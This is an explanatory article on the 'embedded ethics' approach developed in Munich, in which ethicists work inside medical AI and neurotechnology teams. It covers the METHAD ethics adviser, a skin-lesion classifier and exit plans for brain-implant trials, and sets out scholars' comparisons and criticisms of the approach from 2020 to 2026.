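1. The user enters 20 facts about the case, such as how far the treatment may lengthen life or reduce its quality, how likely each effect is, and whether the patient is able to decide.
2. These values go into a "fuzzy cognitive map", a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Some nodes represent facts and others represent principles. A patient's capacity to consent, for example, raises the value of the autonomy node.
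3. Each node adds up the weighted values that reach it, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it on. The program repeats this until the numbers settle.
4. The last node gives the advice, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it). The researchers counted 0.5 or more as approval.

The ethicists advised on which concepts to include and how to connect them. A genetic algorithm then set the weights of the connections. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that produce answers closest to the ethicists' own, and combines and slightly alters them over many generations.

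The team used 69 cases from published casebooks. If a book gave no preferred solution, the institute's ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely advise. The researchers trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this with three different splits, training ten models for each. METHAD agreed with the human answers in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. In the test sets, agreement was 92% on patients' refusal of treatment, 60% on futile treatment and 27% on mental health, for which there were only three cases. These figures measure agreement with ethicists, and Meier and colleagues accept that even committee decisions are not objectively correct.

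The bias analysis concerned questions missing from the form. If the form did not ask whether a treatment would reduce the patient's quality of life, the program would learn to recommend any treatment that extended life enough, provided the patient consented, even if the patient would spend the extra year in excruciating pain. It would also disregard a patient's preference for a shorter but better life. The argument is sound, but the team did not test it by training a version without the question.

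Willem and colleagues draw from the case the general rule that it is better to include a variable when in doubt, because removing an unimportant one later is easier than noticing that an important one is missing. But a long form takes time to fill in, and the METHAD team chose 20 entries as a compromise between detail and ease of use.

Here the ethicists did shape the technology, including its questions and structure. The team also reduced a serious error in the program's scores. When competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, as some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, the program had scored treatment 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did, so the team added training cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor.

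METHAD is nevertheless a weak test of embedding, because nobody could have built an ethics adviser without ethicists. TUM's Facebook-backed Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence funded the project. Lukas Meier told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, that the aim was not a product for clinical use. Meier, Hein and colleagues suggest on the project's website, *METHAD*, that such a program could help train students or give families informal guidance. The idea has been debated more than tested. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review, covered 44 publications, most of which referred to METHAD or to an earlier program for predicting patients' wishes. Only one of the articles contained empirical research.

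### A model card for a skin classifier

*Transformer-based interpretable multi-modal data fusion for skin lesion classification* (Cheslerean-Boghiu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the DR-AI project, describes a system that combines a picture of a skin lesion with facts about the patient, such as age and whether the lesion has bled. The system uses a transformer, a neural network that weighs every part of its input against the others. The developers can then map which parts of the picture and which facts influenced a diagnosis.

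They tested it on two data sets. One had about 1,500 usable smartphone photographs with 21 facts about each patient, and the other had about 25,000 specialist images with only age, sex and the position of the lesion. On both, the system had a higher average sensitivity (the share of actual cases that it identifies) than the models the team compared it with. However, on the smartphone photographs it found 94% of basal cell carcinomas but only 39% of squamous cell carcinomas, another skin cancer. The maps also showed that it gave weight to pen marks that dermatologists had drawn on the skin.

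Theresa Willem, who worked in both medical ethics and STS at TUM, was a co-author. The DR-AI ethics team ran workshops based on model cards and data sheets. A model card describes a model's purpose, the settings where it should not be used and its performance under different conditions. A data sheet does much the same for a data set. According to Willem and colleagues, the discussions contributed to the paper's section on limitations and led to a model card, which the team published as an appendix. The card is meant to let later developers check, for example, performance for overlapping groups of patients. This is useful because the article's main results are divided by disease, not by sex or skin type.

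The system has substantial limitations. Its developers could not check the diagnoses in their data sets and said that others should validate the system on new data. It also has no "none of the above" answer, so if a doctor submits a picture of a condition outside its list, it still assigns a disease from the list, which could lead to unnecessary treatment. Cheslerean-Boghiu and colleagues left this problem for future work. The workshops therefore improved the documentation but did not change the classifier, and the warning will protect patients only if users read it.

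### The end of a brain-implant trial

In NEUROTECH, embedded researchers observed how neuroscientists and patients interacted in trials of brain implants. After a trial ends, the implant may stay in the patient's head, where it can break or need a new battery. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* explains why patients can't count on anyone to maintain it. Insurers may refuse to pay because the device is still experimental, and the manufacturer may stop making compatible parts or go out of business. Patients the implant has helped may then relapse or lose an ability they had regained.

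The embedded researchers concluded that such trials need exit plans and identified who should help write them. In *Where is the exit?*, Schönweitz, Ruess, McLennan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and found that current ways of ending trials fell short of international ethical guidelines. They recommended discussing the end of a trial early and openly with everyone involved.

Others besides the Munich group have recognized the need for a plan. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch research ethics committees, reports that the US National Institutes of Health asks applicants to its BRAIN Initiative to plan for maintaining and eventually removing implants. The study found that plans still differed widely on follow-up care, continued access to the device and its removal.

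An exit plan changes the terms of a trial, not the implant, but it may matter more to a patient than a change in the hardware. Willem and colleagues do not report whether any NEUROTECH trial adopted such a plan. Ruess and Müller's 2026 conference paper, *All's Well that Ends Well*, draws on embedded research in a study of implanted brain-computer interfaces to show how STS researchers can help design the exit. This suggests that the work has moved from identifying the problem towards solving it.

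### Staff, roles and recent work

Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for an embedded researcher throughout a project. They admit that many projects can't afford this, especially in low- and middle-income countries, and ask funders to pay for it. A poorer project can limit the researcher to certain phases and topics, but the researcher may then be absent when the team makes an important decision. Public bodies and universities financed most of the Munich projects, though BIOMAP's funding programme also had support from the pharmaceutical industry.

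Technical colleagues also often mistake the embedded researcher for an ethics board and want a judgement on whether their own research is ethical. The Munich group sees its main task as studying what the technology may do to people and discussing this with the team. Its members may occasionally advise on research ethics, but they want the project plan to limit this work so that they have time for research. Someone who publishes with a team is badly placed to approve its work independently. In practice the two roles can overlap, as with the exit plans in NEUROTECH, which concerned the treatment of research participants, a normal subject for an ethics board.

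After submitting the toolbox paper in December 2023, the group began trying other tools, including ethical impact assessments and an "ethics reference person" who leads detailed discussions within a project. The paper gives no results for these.

The Center for Responsible AI Technologies, which TUM runs with the University of Augsburg and the Munich School of Philosophy, funded MedAIcine as its pilot project. Its two other listed projects are not medical. One began in 2024 with a plan for an AI assistant to help companies use data and develop software responsibly, and the other examines the social effects of AI in industrial production. The center's short descriptions do not mention embedded researchers in either project. The center's events have included a doctoral workshop on AI agents in science in December 2025 and one for young researchers on "responsible physical AI" in October 2026.

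## How others have used, compared and criticised the approach, 2020 to 2026

### Two meanings of one name

Bleher and Braun observed in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023) that "embedded ethics" in AI usually means a way of teaching. The best-known example is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which adds ethics modules to ordinary computer science courses. Students might build a machine-learning model and examine its fairness in the same assignment. Ratti explains in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) that the reasoning is that students who repeatedly meet moral problems in their technical work should learn to anticipate them. Stanford and the University of Toronto have similar programmes.

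Some scholars treat these courses and the Munich method as one approach. Ratti groups the 2022 Munich paper with Harvard's work as research on how to teach AI ethics. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, call embedded ethics both an educational approach and a method for interdisciplinary research, but assess only the courses.

The two approaches overlap, since the Munich researchers also wanted developers to become more alert to ethical problems. But they doubted that courses would be enough, so they proposed putting a trained ethicist in the team. Evidence for one approach is therefore not evidence for the other. Weuts and colleagues cite studies in which modules made ethics more relevant and engaging for students, but these cannot show whether an ethicist in a development team improves the product.

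### Responsible innovation and ELSI research

Ethicists and social scientists worked with scientists long before 2020. Research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of a science dates from the Human Genome Project. McLennan and colleagues name this tradition as one of their models, along with ethics advice in hospitals. Breuer and colleagues point out that ethicists in genomics often had to speak for society at large, whereas those in care robotics had to learn about healthcare in particular, a difference that comes from the technology rather than the method.

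Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is more similar to embedded ethics. A widely cited account by Jack Stilgoe and colleagues gives it four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity (examining one's own assumptions), inclusion and responsiveness. McLennan and colleagues accept that their aims closely resemble those of RRI, but claim two differences.

One difference from RRI is that embedded ethics does not try to govern technology. RRI is largely about policy and institutions, they argue, while an embedded ethicist works beside the developers and picks up problems as they arise. They consider this restraint necessary for open discussion. In an article for Northeastern University in Boston, Daniel Tigard, who worked on the Munich pilot, recalled telling developers, "We're not here to police you – we just want to help" (*Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, Tigard, 2025).

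The claim holds only if "governing" means having authority over the developers. An embedded ethicist tries to influence what the team builds, but cannot forbid a design or punish a company. Writing in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, Breuer and colleagues themselves list embedded ethics among approaches that seek to govern technology "from within".

The other claimed difference is that embedded ethics does not aim to make products acceptable or marketable. McLennan and colleagues cite René von Schomberg's definition of RRI, which mentions both the "(ethical) acceptability" of innovation and its "marketable products". They want to keep ethics separate from such aims because mixing them invites ethics washing. This reading of von Schomberg is rather ungenerous, since "ethical acceptability" can mean that a product deserves acceptance, whether or not anyone buys it.

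In the pilot, the Munich group's researchers criticised the engineers for concentrating on acceptance. But in its 2022 paper the group also expected companies to take up embedded ethics once they saw its value to "the bottom line", and Tigard now presents it to them as a competitive advantage that makes people more likely to adopt their products. An ethicist who sincerely believes this can still give honest advice, but it is harder to tell a client to abandon a product after promising to help it succeed.

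A firmer, practical difference is that RRI sets general aims for research and innovation, while embedded ethics assigns a particular person to a particular team. In *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026) also describe embedded ethics as the more practical of the two.

### Judgement without a common framework

Bleher and Braun, ethicists at the University of Bonn, compared three ways of putting AI ethics into practice. They asked what each one treats as theory and as practice, and how it connects the two. They concluded that in embedded ethics, the theory comes from the training and judgement of the ethicist on the team rather than from a fixed set of principles. Discussions with the developers then connect that judgement to the engineering.

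| Approach | How ethics enters the design | Main shortcomings, according to Bleher and Braun |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded ethics | An ethicist works with the team on problems as they arise | Unclear relation to overarching principles |
| Ethically aligned design | Developers use tools chosen to match established principles | No theory to justify the principles or settle conflicts between them; little use of stakeholders' intuitions |
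| Value sensitive design | The team studies stakeholders' values and turns them into design requirements | Trouble identifying stakeholders and defining values; weak links to overarching principles and to governance |

Bleher and Braun credit embedded ethics with close attention to context but see a danger in relying so heavily on one person. Two ethicists could give opposite advice on similar cases, each with a different justification, and the public might lose trust in the method. An ethicist may also be biased, or may use the position to manipulate the discussion. Bleher and Braun note that the Munich authors had themselves left open how to tell whether an embedded ethicist had done a good job.

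The alternatives still require judgement. Suppose a law required a company to disclose the algorithm behind its shopping recommendations. Bleher and Braun suggest that the commercial damage might be out of proportion to the benefit, so transparency would conflict with fairness to the company. A list containing both principles does not resolve that conflict. They therefore recommend that all three approaches take more account of the reasons behind their principles, law and politics, and the emotions of the people involved, which can reveal that a group feels ignored or mistreated.

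The Munich guidance of 2022 partly addresses this criticism by requiring ethicists to state their theoretical position and explain why it suits the project. Colleagues can then challenge the reasoning, but two ethicists may still disagree. Moerenhout and colleagues require something similar in their method and admit that people dispute whether openness about the framework is enough.

It may also be unrealistic to expect consistency from principles alone. Ratti points out that people weigh principles against each other rather than applying them as rules, and that each community has to work out more specific standards over time. Embedded ethicists could develop such standards if they published their reasoning and compared cases. Weuts and colleagues, who include Bleher, repeated the objection in 2025, saying that embedded ethics offers too little guidance for decisions across different contexts.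 But that passage is about university courses, so it adds nothing new about ethicists in development teams.

### Distance from the developers

For *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023), Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues interviewed 20 German-speaking experts about AI for dementia care. One technology researcher said that ethicists need professional distance and so should not belong to the same institute as the developers, but also wanted ethicists to contribute constructive ideas during a project instead of judging its results afterwards. This is a single opinion, and it supports the Munich model as much as it challenges it. The concern about distance is still reasonable, because people who share a workplace and publish together may find it hard to tell each other that a project is a mistake.

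The pilot's separate funding partly addressed the concern about ethicists' independence, although three of the four partners belonged to the same university. Moerenhout and colleagues go further and propose paying ethicists through a grant or a central body, though they concede that a central body would take considerable time and organisation to set up. They also suggest that ethicists paid directly by a company have a contract that guarantees independent work, for example by allowing them to publish their findings.

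Embedded researchers may also end up serving the host project at the expense of their own work. Breuer and colleagues review a series of such complaints:

- Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys described a "subordination-service" relationship in 2008. Social scientists in this position come under pressure to deliver what a grant requires and to help commercialise the technology.
- Ana Viseu objected in 2015 that embedded researchers had to care for a technology without a meaningful part in the research, which devalued their expertise.
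- Erik Fisher and colleagues called their own relationship with the scientists they worked with "deceptive", because they had to avoid raising problems openly.

The Munich researchers responded by changing roles as the work went on. For example, the roboticists invited them to the automatica trade fair, implicitly to represent "ethics", but the researchers also used the visit for their own research.

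In the largest joint study, however, they adopted the host's question of how to involve users in designing the robot, and left aside whether the robot should be built at all. A good working relationship can make it awkward to return to that question.

### What ethicists can change in companies

In 2020, a TUM interviewer asked Buyx how to stop embedded ethics from becoming ethics washing. Buyx replied that nobody could be certain of preventing it, and that much depended on openness and a willingness to act on ethical advice. A company under commercial pressure may lack both. McLennan and colleagues cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google and suggested borrowing "ethics seals" and compliance programmes from other industries. They insisted that ethics must not become another form of self-regulation.

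For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. Most were engineers or product managers. The study did not test the Munich method, but the interviewees were trying to influence products that belonged to other teams, the problem that worried the method's authors.

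One interviewee's group had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find teams to work with. Access often depended on whether somebody in a product team happened to care about fairness and had time to help. Another interviewee's group had tried embedding itself in product teams, but it joined each project at a different stage, with different resources and a different view of what was going on. The Munich guidance calls for regular meetings from the outset and a written protocol, which might have prevented some of this but would not have given the group any authority over the product.

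Ahlawat and colleagues found that the more successful ethics teams had established release procedures, documentation requirements and tools that other teams could reuse. The ethics team at one social media company lacked the demographic data to compare groups of users, so it devised a simple measure of how much individual users' experiences differed. The team expected that using this measure would also help reduce differences between groups.

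Staff had the most success when they could present a change as a response to regulation or an improvement in product quality. Other concerns were harder to pursue, especially harms that had not yet happened. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". For example, staff could object on grounds of quality to a face-recognition system that often fails for dark-skinned people, but not to an employer using a system that works perfectly to watch its workers all day.

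These accounts come from people describing their own influence, and product managers might remember events differently. Still, they suggest that putting an ethicist on the team solves only part of the problem. Ahlawat and colleagues think future regulation could help, and Buyx also holds that embedded ethics needs laws alongside it.

Tigard's work at Northeastern brings the Munich approach to industry. In June 2025 the university's Responsible AI Practice held a workshop on who embedded ethicists are and how to train them. According to Tigard, the Practice's ethicists and technical experts often work with an organisation for months, and the Practice also offers shorter executive courses. These courses may spread awareness, but they lack the continuing exchange that the 2022 guidance requires. According to the article, early attention to ethics can help companies avoid redesigns and a backlash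 from users. The article names no clients and reports no results, so it is evidence that Northeastern offers the approach to companies, but not that companies have changed their products as a result.

### The people affected

Moerenhout and colleagues, who work in New Zealand, observe that the Munich toolbox suggests ways to involve the people who will use a technology but does not require their involvement. An ethicist and engineers can therefore cooperate closely without ever meeting those people.

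They use an invented case to illustrate what a team might miss. Helena is 81, lives alone and has recently had a fall. Her children want to install a camera and a pill box that tracks whether she takes her medicine. She refuses but will not fully explain why. She is hiding a relationship with a neighbour, sometimes skips her diabetes medicine when she feels unwell, and fears that her children will stop visiting if a machine can watch her instead. The children tell her to accept the devices or move into residential care. A development team could easily identify a conflict between safety and privacy, but it would probably not guess what privacy means to Helena.

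The authors' alternative, the Pathway for Integrating Ethics, combines embedded ethics with co-design, in which the people affected help to design the solution. It has four steps, which a team can repeat:

1. Ethicists and designers agree on the terms and scope of their work, including how to protect the ethicists' independence.
2. The ethicists review the literature and consult a small group of older people, carers and health workers. They turn the main conflicts into short cases.
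3. A larger and more varied group discusses the cases and possible solutions. It should include people who would refuse the technology.
4. The designers build the preferred solutions into a prototype, with the ethicists' help, and return to the group as the design develops.

The criticism is justified for the Munich guidance but less so for the group's practice. The care-robot team held focus groups with health workers and members of the public, and the BIOMAP researchers interviewed patient representatives. However, Breuer and colleagues' account of the robot trial mentions no focus groups specifically for older people who receive care, although GARMI is meant for them.

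Their participation would still be difficult if it were required. Several experts interviewed by Schicktanz and colleagues said that people with dementia may be unable to communicate what they want from a device, and that short projects leave little time to find out. Moerenhout and colleagues accept that designers could consult people, or hire an ethicist, merely for show. Moerenhout and colleagues have worked out their pathway for assistive technology but do not report a trial of it.

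### Wider use and evidence of effects

Other groups have developed their own forms of embedded ethics. Afroogh and colleagues proposed a version for disaster management in 2023. The Center for Neurotechnology in the United States had a dedicated ethics team for ten years. Moerenhout and colleagues count the centre among the earlier experiments that ideally made the ethicist a full member of the team, so it is better seen as a parallel case than as a product of the Munich proposal.

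The centre's experience also shows how hard it is to measure the success of ethics work. Tubig and colleagues, writing about the centre, suggested judging such work by the usual standards of academic productivity, such as grants, publications and careers. Moerenhout and colleagues object that these standards do not measure how ethically sound the technology is. An ethics team could publish widely without changing any device. Moerenhout and colleagues would assess both the collaboration and the finished product, but they leave the criteria, and who should apply them, to later work.

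The problem is older than embedded ethics. Breuer and colleagues report a common concern that researchers who join technical projects say little about any clear effects of their work, especially practical changes in the science or engineering. In the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, the ethics and society team struggled to gain the technical researchers' trust and find ways to influence the project's direction. The Munich group's data recorder is only one feature of one robot, but it is a more concrete result than many such projects can offer.

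A project could collect better evidence with modest effort by recording each problem the ethicist raised, what the team decided and whether the design changed. Developers might have made some of those changes anyway, so a more convincing study would also follow similar teams without an ethicist. It would need to record rejected advice too, because a list of improvements cannot show whether an ethicist has any influence when the developers disagree.
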